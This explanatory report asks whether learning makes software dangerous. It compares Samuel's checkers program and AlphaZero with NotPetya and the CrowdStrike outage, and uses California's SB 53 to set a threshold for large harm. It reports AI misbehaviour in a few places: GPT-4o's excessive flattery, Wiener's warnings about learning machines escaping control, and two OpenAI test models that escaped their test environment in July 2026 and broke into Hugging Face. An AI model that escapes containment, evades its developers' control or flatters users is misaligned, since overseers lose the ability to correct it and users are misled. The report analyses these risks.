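# Would today's computers be dangerous if they could learn? Narrow and general systems compared

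## The claim, its terms and a measure of large harm

Researchers in artificial intelligence call a system narrow if it performs well only in one domain or a few closely related ones, such as chess or speech recognition. A general system performs well across many domains, including tasks its makers did not build it for. The difference is a matter of degree. People often use this distinction in debates about safety to explain why computers, which are already in hospitals, banks and power grids, have not done more damage. They argue that the software on these computers does one job in one way and cannot learn another, and that the same machines would become dangerous if they ran software that learns.

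The argument combines a description (current software cannot learn or adapt), a causal claim (this is what limits its harm) and a prediction (existing machines would be dangerous if their software could learn). Each can be wrong without the others being wrong. A single deployed program that adapts would refute the description, but not show whether learning has anything to do with harm. A program that cannot learn but did great damage would count against the causal claim. The prediction depends partly on what software the machines' memory and processors can run.

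Ten years ago the description was close to the standard view. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, described the AI of the day as narrow: good at chess or the quiz show *Jeopardy*, and at some classes of problem such as Atari games. Motherboard's *Its Way Too Early to Be Afraid of a Superintelligent AI*, an undated article from the early years of deep learning, claimed that what each narrow program learned was useless for any other purpose. It described AI systems as "rigidly fixed in their functionality", with no means of changing what or how they learned. The description is now out of date, because a single language model can translate, write software and work on mathematics.

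The phrase "cannot learn" was ambiguous even at the time. The programs that Motherboard described had learned from examples during development but could not redesign how they learned. Eric Drexler's 2019 report on AI services for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute separates learning from competence and treats the ability to learn as one capability among others. A program can be extremely competent after it has stopped learning, or learn quickly while it is still bad at everything.

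A more careful version of the argument attributes the danger to generality rather than learning. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies two dangers as inherent to advanced general-purpose systems and absent from narrow ones: loss of control, where people cannot reliably correct or shut down a system, and substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper uses this distinction to sort legal provisions, so it carries less weight than a finding about incidents would. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* accepts the point about loss of control but rejects the one about weapons, arguing that a malicious expert needs only a model with strong biological capabilities. Much of this dispute depends on whether a specialised biology model counts as narrow, and on how much expertise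 its user already has. Transformer's argument is mostly about what could happen, and one of its main examples of harm already done, the excessive flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, concerns a general chatbot. Still, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review mainly about general-purpose AI, also warns that narrow systems in medicine, advertising and banking can pose significant risks.

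### Breadth, autonomy, adaptation and reach

Testing the argument requires separating properties that the word "intelligent" tends to run together.

*Breadth*, or generality, is the range of domains in which a system performs well. A chess computer has almost none, while a chatbot that explains a tax form, translates a letter and repairs a spreadsheet formula has a good deal. Researchers who have tried to measure generality disagree about what to count.

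*Autonomy* is how much a system does without a person choosing or approving each step. For example, a thermostat switches the heating on and off all winter without anyone approving each change.

*Adaptation* is any change in a system's behaviour that comes from what it encounters while in use. A phone keyboard adapts when it begins to suggest a surname that its owner often types. An ordinary thermostat responds to the temperature but does not adapt, because a reading of 17 degrees has the same effect in March as it had in December, whatever happened in between.

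*Reach* is the number of machines or people a system can affect, together with the permissions it holds over them. A phone's update service, for example, can replace parts of the operating system on millions of handsets overnight. Reach comes largely from deployment. Code that has little reach on a test bench gains a great deal once a company has installed it everywhere with administrator rights.

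These properties vary independently. The thermostat is autonomous and narrow. A chatbot with no tools is broad but has little autonomy, since it responds only when someone writes to it. If its developer connects the same model to a browser and a command line and lets it keep working on its own, it becomes an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools. Its breadth hardly changes, but its autonomy and reach increase sharply. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists, developers and officials, identifies this ability to act directly on other systems as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models.

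*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) turns similar distinctions into scales from 0 to 5 and scores four systems. Its "efficacy" scale, which is similar to reach, combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. The surroundings can be a simulation, a setting where people carry out the system's suggestions, or the physical world. A fourth scale, omitted below, grades the complexity of a system's goals.

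| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and the tool-using chatbot have the same level of autonomy but very different levels of generality. The car can kill someone, yet it is less general than the chatbot without tools, which can do physical harm only through a person who acts on what it writes. Two researchers scored the four systems by judgement, and all four are now old, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the exact numbers. The scheme also has no separate scale for adaptation, and its measure of efficacy does not count how many copies of a system are running.

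Because the properties combine, a high value on one of them means little alone. For example, a thermostat with complete autonomy still controls only a boiler. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access limits to risk, holds that "autonomy multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction". It grades autonomy in five steps, from a system that only answers prompts to one that can acquire resources, start further agents or modify its own deployment. A separate axis covers the domain of use, on the grounds that the worst case for a given capability depends on where it is used, for example in infrastructure control. Multiplication is a metaphor here, since nobody has measured the factor, but it explains why a small fault in a system with wide permissions can matter more than a large fault in a system with none.

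### How a language model learns, and where it can still change

Adaptation needs more explanation because large language models, the systems at the centre of current debate, learn in one period and are used in another.

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. At the start of training the weights are random. A training program feeds in a passage, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The program then compares this prediction with the token that really comes next. If the network gave that token the probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and large when *p* is small. Calculus gives, for every weight *w*, the direction in which a small change would reduce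 the error, and the program takes a small step that way:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*)

Here *η* is the size of the step. After the program has repeated this over trillions of tokens, the network predicts text very well. Further training on example answers and on ratings of the network's own answers turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

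After training a model, the developer stops changing its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freeze is easy to overlook. The freeze makes the evaluation useful because users receive the same model that testers examined. From then on, the output depends on the weights and the input, and only the input varies. (Most chatbots also choose among likely tokens partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers, but this involves no learning.) If the developer wants the model to benefit from users' feedback, it collects the feedback, trains a new version, tests that version and releases it.

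The Oxford post illustrates the drawbacks with an imaginary programming assistant called CodeBot. CodeBot was trained in January, so it does not know about a software library released in March. It also repeats a mistake in a team's code after a hundred corrections. If its weights instead changed whenever a programmer accepted, rejected or corrected a suggestion, after six months its users would be working with a different model from the one the testers approved. This alternative is called continual learning, which means updating a model's weights from experience during use while keeping what the model already knew. According to the post, published in January 2026, the most advanced models did not yet have continual learning at scale. Researchers disagree about how far off it is and how much it matters.

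A frozen model can adapt all the same, because weights are only one of three places where experience can leave a mark.

The most immediate way a model can learn is from its current input. For example, if a user pastes in five product codes from a private numbering scheme, each with its meaning, the model can decode a sixth. Researchers call this in-context learning. It matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because the results of the agent's actions become part of its input. When a command fails, the error message is added to the input, and the model produces a different command next. The model's weights don't change, so the adaptation is lost when the session ends.

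Stored notes let what a model picks up in one session last into later ones. Software around the model can save a user's name, a team's conventions or a list of methods that did not work, and add that text to the input of a later session. The Oxford post does not count this kind of memory, or document retrieval, as learning, because the model is only looking something up. It also states that deployed models learn nothing from their conversations. That is true of a frozen model's weights but too strong for a whole product with a memory attached. An agent that reads its own record of yesterday's failures behaves differently today, and people affected by its actions may see no difference between this and learning that changes the weights.

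Changes to the weights are the hardest to undo. An operator who finds a harmful document in a system's memory can delete it. According to the Oxford post, nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights, and the weights that store new skills also store the trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, with no barrier between them. A developer that has kept an older copy can restore it, but loses everything useful the model has learned since. A note in memory affects the sessions that load it, whereas new weights affect everyone who uses that copy of the model.

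The claim that "present software cannot learn" is largely true of the weights of today's language models during use, but the models' behaviour does adapt through inputs and notes. If adaptation is what makes software dangerous, this form of it is already in wide use.

### What counts as large harm

"Dangerous" also needs a threshold, because otherwise any accident would confirm the argument and any year without accidents would refute it. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, provides a usable one. Its requirements for developers of the most advanced models took effect on January 1, 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

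The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from a single incident. In that incident the model must also be doing one of a few listed things:

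- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information the public can already find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from other software where the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

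Only the statute's numbers and its single-incident condition are useful for comparing different kinds of software. The statute applies to frontier models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output, adaptable to many tasks and trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Chess programs, computer viruses and social media feeds all fall outside that definition, so using it here would exclude narrow software from the start. The statute also concerns risks, while the cases here concern harm that has happened. In this report, large harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one incident involving any kind of software. Damage includes lost business, which estimates of computer failures often count. The statute's word "property" covers intangible property but may not cover lost business.

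The threshold of 50 people is a legislative choice. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft of the bill set it at more than 100 people, and legislators later halved that number but kept the billion-dollar figure. An incident that kills 45 people is a disaster even though it falls below the threshold, so smaller harms need to be reported with their own figures.

The single-incident condition causes a bigger problem, because some harm arrives slowly or in small amounts. A service that took 20 dollars' worth of sleep or time from each of 100 million people would do two billion dollars of damage without any incident. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes such effects as systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones,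 and the accumulative ones include mass unemployment and the erosion of people's grasp of what is true. Diffuse harm is also harder to attribute, since many other causes act on the same people over the same years. A social media feed's failure to reach the threshold is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

The threshold also excludes events that cause little harm but reveal something alarming about a system. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials found the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. OpenAI has since asked for a wider law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

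Intent should be recorded separately from the size of the harm. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes misuse, where someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm, from malfunction, where the system fails or behaves unexpectedly, and warns that one event can be both. Intent matters to the argument about learning because a person who means harm can do the adapting for the software, by choosing the target, studying the defences and rewriting the program after a failed attempt. The damage done by a fixed program may then depend heavily on what its user has learned. Each case below therefore includes the system's breadth, autonomy, adaptation and reach, whether anyone intended harm, and what harm followed.

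## Programs that learn one game: Samuel's checkers player and AlphaZero

The idea that a machine can do only what people tell it to do is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage. She wrote that the engine cannot originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that is true of all machines, the main danger is that people will give them bad orders.

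The best-known answer came from the mathematician Alan Turing (1950), who argued that Lovelace had evidence only about the machines of her time, and that the Analytical Engine, given enough storage and speed, could have imitated any digital machine that learns. He also thought the objection confused knowing a rule with knowing everything that follows from it. He had set up a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. Someone with the program's text could have worked out each reply, but only by doing the computation. Software can therefore surprise people even if, like this program, it does not learn.

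Learning makes prediction harder still. Turing considered how a machine can change its rules by learning if its rules determine everything it does. The basic rules stay fixed and include instructions for changing other, more temporary rules. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

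### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn in 8 or 10 hours of machine time to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He saw two routes to machine learning. One was to reward and punish a randomly connected network, which should eventually produce general-purpose learning machines but needed far larger networks than anyone could then build. The other was to write a highly organised program that could learn only specific things and had to be rewritten for each new application. He took the second route, so his checkers program was narrow by design.

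Samuel's program chose its moves by searching. Nobody can examine every possible game of checkers, so the program looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and went further when a capture was pending, up to a limit of 20. It scored the position at the end of each line of play and worked backwards, assuming it would always choose the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest. A move usually took about 30 seconds.

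The score was a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Each *f* is a feature of the board, such as how much more freedom to move one side has than the other, and each *w* is the weight the program gives it. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, regularly replacing the least useful one with another from the reserve list. Learning could not alter the weight of a further feature, the advantage in pieces, because this feature defined the program's goal. If Samuel reversed its sign, the program played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose, and learning made it better at that.

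The program learned by comparing two judgements. It saved the score of the position in front of it, played its move, and after the opponent's reply searched ahead from the new position. Samuel called the difference between the later score and the saved one *delta*. A positive delta suggested that the first score had been too low, so features that had pushed it up deserved more weight and features that had pulled it down deserved less. The program made this change indirectly. For each feature it kept a number *C*, which recorded how often the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta:

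*C*(new) = *C*(old) + (*s* − *C*(old)) / *N*

Here *s* is +1 if the signs agreed on this move and −1 if they did not. *N* starts at 16 and rises with use, so each move has less and less effect.

Suppose that only two adjustable features matter and that the pieces are level. Mobility has *C* = 0.40 and weight 16, and control of the centre has *C* = 0.21 and weight 8. The program is ahead on mobility by 3 and behind in the centre by 2, so the position scores 16 × 3 − 8 × 2 = 32. After the next exchange of moves, the search returns a score of 52, so delta is +20. Mobility's contribution to the original score had the same sign as delta, so its *C* rises to 0.40 + 0.60/16 = 0.4375. The centre's contribution had the opposite sign, so its *C* falls to 0.21 − 1.21/16 ≈ 0.134.

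The program then turns these numbers back into weights. The feature with the largest *C* gets the maximum weight, here 16. Any other feature's weight is the maximum divided by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the ratio of the largest *C* to that feature's *C*, rounded down. For the centre, this ratio was about 1.9 before the update, which gave a weight of 16/2 = 8. It is now about 3.3, so the weight drops to 16/8 = 2. With the new weights, the original position would have scored 16 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 44, much closer to the 52 that the search found later.

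For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights during the game, while Beta kept its own fixed. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. When Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, on the assumption that its learning had gone wrong. In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and its play went from extremely poor to what people described as better than average. The learning was erratic, partly because the opponent's bad moves misled it. After changes to the method, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6.

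Alpha also played against people and kept adjusting its weights as it played, so at least one program in 1959 could adapt in use. But after the first 28 games it still had not learned to win a standard ending with two kings against one. Years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported a much better learning method, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

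### The dispute in *Science*

The checkers program alarmed Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that learning machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. He reasoned that people may be able to understand anything a machine does if they have long enough, but the machine may finish before they understand it, when it is too late to prevent harm.

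Speed is most dangerous when the goal is badly chosen. Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of launching nuclear weapons. It would have to train on war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. Wiener therefore advised checking, before starting such a machine, that its goal is what people truly want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

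Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and gives out nothing that people have not put in, except when it malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes a version of the reply in which Samuel contradicts Wiener by name.

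Samuel had the stronger argument about whether machines have a will, in the case of checkers. The piece-advantage feature set the program's aim, and learning could not change that aim. Wiener did invite this reply by comparing intelligent machines to clever slaves who end up dominating their masters, but most of his examples do not require a machine to have a will. In one, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by filling the warehouse with bottles nobody will buy, and the owner finds out six months too late. The factory has no intentions and does not need to learn anything to cause this harm.

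Samuel's reply is weak on the question of foresight. "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" is true in the sense that the program, its starting weights and its opponents' moves determine everything it does, but the programmer may still not know what will come out. During the first 28 games, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point, and two of them later returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel wrote the procedure that produced those weights, but did not choose them and could not have listed them in advance. Wiener likewise argued in *God and Golem, Inc* that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, said the cliché that a computer does only what it is programmed to do "has begun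 to wear thin" now that computers played checkers and proved theorems.

According to Wiener, Samuel's checkers program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period, until Samuel, who was no expert, took some instruction and began to win again. Burck (1964) reported instead in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program "now consistently beats him".

Burck's article also reports Samuel's explanation that the program won because it could make, in a few seconds, a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant this to show that the machine was not superior to people, but it also supports Wiener's concern. A person who needs years to check an analysis cannot check it before the machine acts on it.

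Wiener's conclusion goes too far on a different point, because people can sometimes stop a machine whose actions they cannot foresee. Samuel could switch the learning off for a test or return the program to an earlier state by hand, and he had half a minute per move to do so. The program escaped his control only in that he could not predict its moves or, for a while, beat it. For a loss of control to matter, the machine's actions must also be fast or hard to undo, and they must affect something people care about. A missile system can meet those conditions with or without learning, and Wiener thought such systems probably already used automata that did not learn.

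Wiener and Samuel agreed more than their exchange suggests about where the fault would lie. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people who did not realise what machines could and could not do. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) objected to blaming the computer "for man's failings" and judged that Wiener's fears had turned out to be "largely unjustified". Twenty years without a disaster is some evidence against the more urgent warnings, but it is weak evidence about learning machines, because very few computers in use by 1981 ran programs that learned.

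Samuel also expected people's control over machines to grow with their understanding of them. Burck reports the view that machines would modify their own rules and design other machines, but only after people understood the process well enough to show them how. Samuel allowed for one exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but he thought building it was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. No one has copied the brain, but training a randomly connected network, an approach Samuel had set aside in 1959, later produced far stronger players than his checkers program, and their makers understood much less about how they chose their moves.

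### AlphaZero

The best-known of these is AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018. David Silver and colleagues gave it the rules of a game but no human games, opening moves or advice about good positions. Its neural network had to form its own features from the raw board position, whereas Samuel had to think of 38 features for checkers himself.

The network takes in a position and produces two outputs, neither of which is useful before training. One is a probability for each legal move, a guess about which moves are worth examining. The other is a value *v* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), which estimates the result for the player to move.

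The program then trains by repeatedly playing games against itself. Before each move, it simulates 800 lines of play from the current position, using the network's probabilities to choose which moves to explore and its values to evaluate the resulting positions. Promising moves get more of the 800 visits, and the program plays one of the most visited moves. It chooses moves for both sides this way until the game ends, then scores the result as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Every position from the game becomes a training example. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its probabilities closer to each move's share of the visits and its value closer to the final result.

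For example, the network might give a certain move a probability of 0.20 and the position a value of 0.1. If 480 of the 800 visits then go to that move, the target for its probability is 480/800 = 0.60. If the player goes on to win, the target for the value is 1, and the error on the value is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. Training reduces both errors a little across many thousands of positions at once. The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network better targets. As in Samuel's program, training moves a quick estimate towards the result of a slower calculation. The program plays against itself, so its opponent is always at about the right level.

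Silver and colleagues trained the program on chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board) and Go. They then played it against the strongest specialised programs of the time.

| Game | Length of training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | Won 155 games of 1,000 and lost 6; the rest were draws |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91% of games |
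| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program | Won 61% of games |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after only four hours of training. Training was this quick in large part because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. The full nine hours of training came to 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years of work for a single chip. Stockfish has since adopted a neural network, and the general models of 2026 can both play games and prove theorems.

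The name AlphaZero can refer to a fairly general learning method or to the three narrow systems that DeepMind produced with it. The same algorithm and basic network design mastered three games that had each needed specialised software. But DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game. The chess network could not play Go, because its inputs described an 8 by 8 board and its outputs were chess moves, and nothing it had learned helped the Go network.

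Unlike AlphaZero, a general system doesn't need new weights for each domain. A chatbot can translate a passage and write a spreadsheet formula with the same weights. AlphaZero also needed someone to supply the rules of each new game before it could begin, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a recent test of generality, presents AI systems with unfamiliar games without instructions.

Wiener had already written in *God and Golem* that a learning game-player could in principle take over any task with a clear, objective test of success. Such a program has nothing to learn from when the test keeps changing, as in the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*. Besides a clear test, AlphaZero needed exact rules for what each move would do and a way to play millions of games quickly. Board games meet all these conditions, but a hospital or a company doesn't unless someone first builds a very good simulation of it.

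### Why nobody was hurt

Both programs were narrow, but they had a good deal of autonomy within the game, since they played whole games without anyone approving their moves. They differed in adaptation. Samuel's program, though weaker, kept learning while it played people, whereas AlphaZero's weights were frozen during its matches. AlphaZero's search adapted to the position but did not change the network. Nobody intended harm with either program, and neither caused any.

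The programs' harmlessness is better explained by how little they could do than by any limit on their learning. Either program could only choose a legal move, and the worst result of a bad move was a lost game. Even a mistake about the goal would have done little harm. If Samuel had accidentally reversed the sign of the piece advantage, his program would have played to lose, and he would have noticed after a few games. In Wiener's missile system, the same kind of mistake, learned just as efficiently, could kill millions of people.

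Learning is therefore not enough to make software dangerous, even when the program becomes far better at its task than the people who wrote it. The two cases are much weaker evidence about programs that learn while connected to something other than a board game. A social media feed, for instance, is also narrow and learns from the responses to what it shows, but those responses come from its users.

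## Fixed software that cost billions: NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update

NotPetya and a faulty update from the company CrowdStrike each cost businesses billions of dollars, though neither could learn. Samuel's checkers program and AlphaZero, which learned a great deal, hurt nobody. NotPetya was malware, meaning software that attackers write to damage or misuse other people's computers, while the CrowdStrike update caused its damage by accident.

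### NotPetya

Companies doing business in Ukraine used an accounting program called M.E.Doc to send tax data to the government. According to the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), attackers had broken into the system M.E.Doc's maker used to send out updates by mid-April 2017. They put a backdoor, a hidden way in, inside the updates, which customers' computers automatically checked for and installed. On June 27 they used this route to release NotPetya.

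From there the program spread without anyone directing it. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes two ways it moved between Windows machines. One was EternalBlue, a tool developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked by a hacking group that April. It worked on computers that lacked Microsoft's fix, or patch. NotPetya also collected administrators' passwords from the memory of machines it had entered and used them to get into others, including patched ones. On each machine it encrypted data and displayed a ransom demand. Some victims paid within hours, but the attackers had not designed the program to keep track of the decryption codes, so the ransom demand only disguised an attack meant to destroy data.

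NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines at the drug company Merck in 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. The early rate was about 110 machines a second. At that rate, if an administrator had seen the first screen go dark and spent one minute finding out whom to call, NotPetya would have infected more than 6,000 further machines in that minute.

NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the country's largest oil producer, Rosneft. Yet the United States had blamed Russia for the attack by February 2018, as Insurance Journal (2018) reported. Two years later the U.S. Department of Justice, in *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive Malware* (2020), announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers and accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. If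 the charges are right, the attackers damaged their own country's companies because they could not control what they had released. Wiener feared that machines would escape their makers' control by learning, but NotPetya escaped simply by copying itself faster than anyone could follow.

Recovery took days for some victims and weeks for others. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days, and staff at its terminals in New York and New Jersey worked on paper. Customers of TNT Express, a FedEx subsidiary, still faced delays after six weeks. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost the computers it used for surgery, cardiology and radiology for about a week and its administrative systems for almost a month.

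### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that organisations install on their computers to detect intruders. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early in startup so it is running before any malware. An ordinary program that fails usually closes without affecting the rest of the computer, but Windows shuts down the whole machine when software in the kernel tries to read memory that isn't there.

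To keep up with attackers' methods, CrowdStrike frequently sends Falcon small files of rules, which the program compares with activity on the computer. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 fields, although the code that fed data to these rules supplied only 20 values. The mistake had no effect for months because every earlier rule of this type accepted anything in the 21st field, so Falcon never needed a 21st value. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required something specific there. Falcon tried to read the missing value from beyond the end of the list, and the computer crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because it used the same 21-field definition.

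CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file reached 8.5 million Windows devices in those 78 minutes. That is about 109,000 a minute, and the file did not need to copy itself from one machine to another. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage hit every airline in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, and roughly 75% of the top healthcare organisations and banks.

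Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not restore the others. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to fix each machine by hand unless their administrators could automate the job. By July 29, ten days after the update, about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were online again, which is within normal weekly variation.

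Falcon contains machine-learning models, but the faulty file was separate from them. CrowdStrike's staff had written the file's rules, and nothing in it could change in response to activity on a customer's computer.

### Whether the losses count as large harm

Both incidents pass the billion-dollar threshold on the main estimates, which measure quite different things.

| Incident | Estimated loss | Who lost it | Basis |
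|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | $1.8 billion | Eight listed companies that it hit directly | Company filings and press reports, collected by Crosignani and colleagues |
| NotPetya | $7.3 billion | Customers of those companies | Statistical comparison by Crosignani and colleagues |
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion | Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft | A model built by the insurance firm Parametrix |
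| CrowdStrike | $0.4–1.5 billion | Insurers | A preliminary estimate by the analytics firm CyberCube |

The $1.8 billion figure is the firmest of these, but it is almost certainly too low as a total. It leaves out hospitals, governments, private companies and every firm in Ukraine. NotPetya did 80% of its damage in Ukraine, according to the security company ESET, cited in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The figure also includes only $670 million for Merck, the company's costs in 2017. SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* reports that Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers, so one victim's claim alone exceeds the threshold.

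The estimate for customers is less certain. Crosignani and colleagues compared the profits of companies that bought from the eight victims with those of similar companies that did not. After the attack, the customers' annual operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points more, or about $13 million for a company with $1 billion in assets. The first version of the study put the customers' total loss at $15 billion (Roland, 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*). The revised version a year later halved that estimate, but the attack passes the threshold without either figure.

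The claim that the CrowdStrike outage cost billions relies heavily on one model. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such events, published *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) within a week of the outage, before companies could have added up their costs. But the report's estimate omits knock-on losses and all losses outside the Fortune 500, and even if it were five times too high, the true figure would still exceed $1 billion. CyberCube's estimate of insured losses, reported by CIO Dive, provides a rough check. Parametrix estimates that insurance covers 10% to 20% of such losses. If that share also holds for CyberCube's figures, the total loss was between $2 billion and $15 billion.

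The CrowdStrike example depends on counting lost business as damage. The update crashed computers without encrypting their data, so a court that read "damage to property" narrowly might find much less than a billion dollars in damage. NotPetya is the clearer example because it left machines and data unusable. Neither example depends on deaths. The New Jersey judges noted that there was no evidence that NotPetya had injured or killed anyone, although the Justice Department called the disruption at Heritage Valley a threat to public health and safety.

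### What produced the scale

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many parts fail together because they share a weakness. Suppose a hospital has two computers, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If every failure comes from an update that both receive, they fail together about once in 100 days, and neither can back up the other. The US Council of Economic Advisers made the same point about whole economies, where cyber threats are correlated across firms because firms share vulnerabilities.

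The victims' losses fit this explanation. The advertising group WPP lost about $15 million to NotPetya, the least of the eight companies, and Crosignani and colleagues attribute this to its systems not being fully integrated. Having a variety of suppliers also protected the victims' customers. Profits did not fall at customers that already had five or more suppliers in the affected industry, but fell at those with fewer.

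Shared weaknesses do less damage when the software that exploits them has few permissions. Falcon could stop a whole computer because it ran in the kernel. NotPetya gained comparable power by stealing administrators' passwords. In both cases the victims had granted the permissions themselves, because a security program has to see everything on a machine and an administrator has to be able to repair it.

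The victims had also set their computers to accept updates from M.E.Doc and CrowdStrike automatically. CrowdStrike had good reason to hurry, because a rule about a new attack is of little use if it arrives after the attack. It released new versions of Falcon itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, but it sent the rule files to everyone at once.

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited, the file would have crashed about 85,000 computers. If losses rise in proportion to the number of machines, the Fortune 500 would have lost about $54 million. The incident would have fallen far below the threshold for large harm, even though the file would have had the same fault, the same permissions and the same inability to learn.

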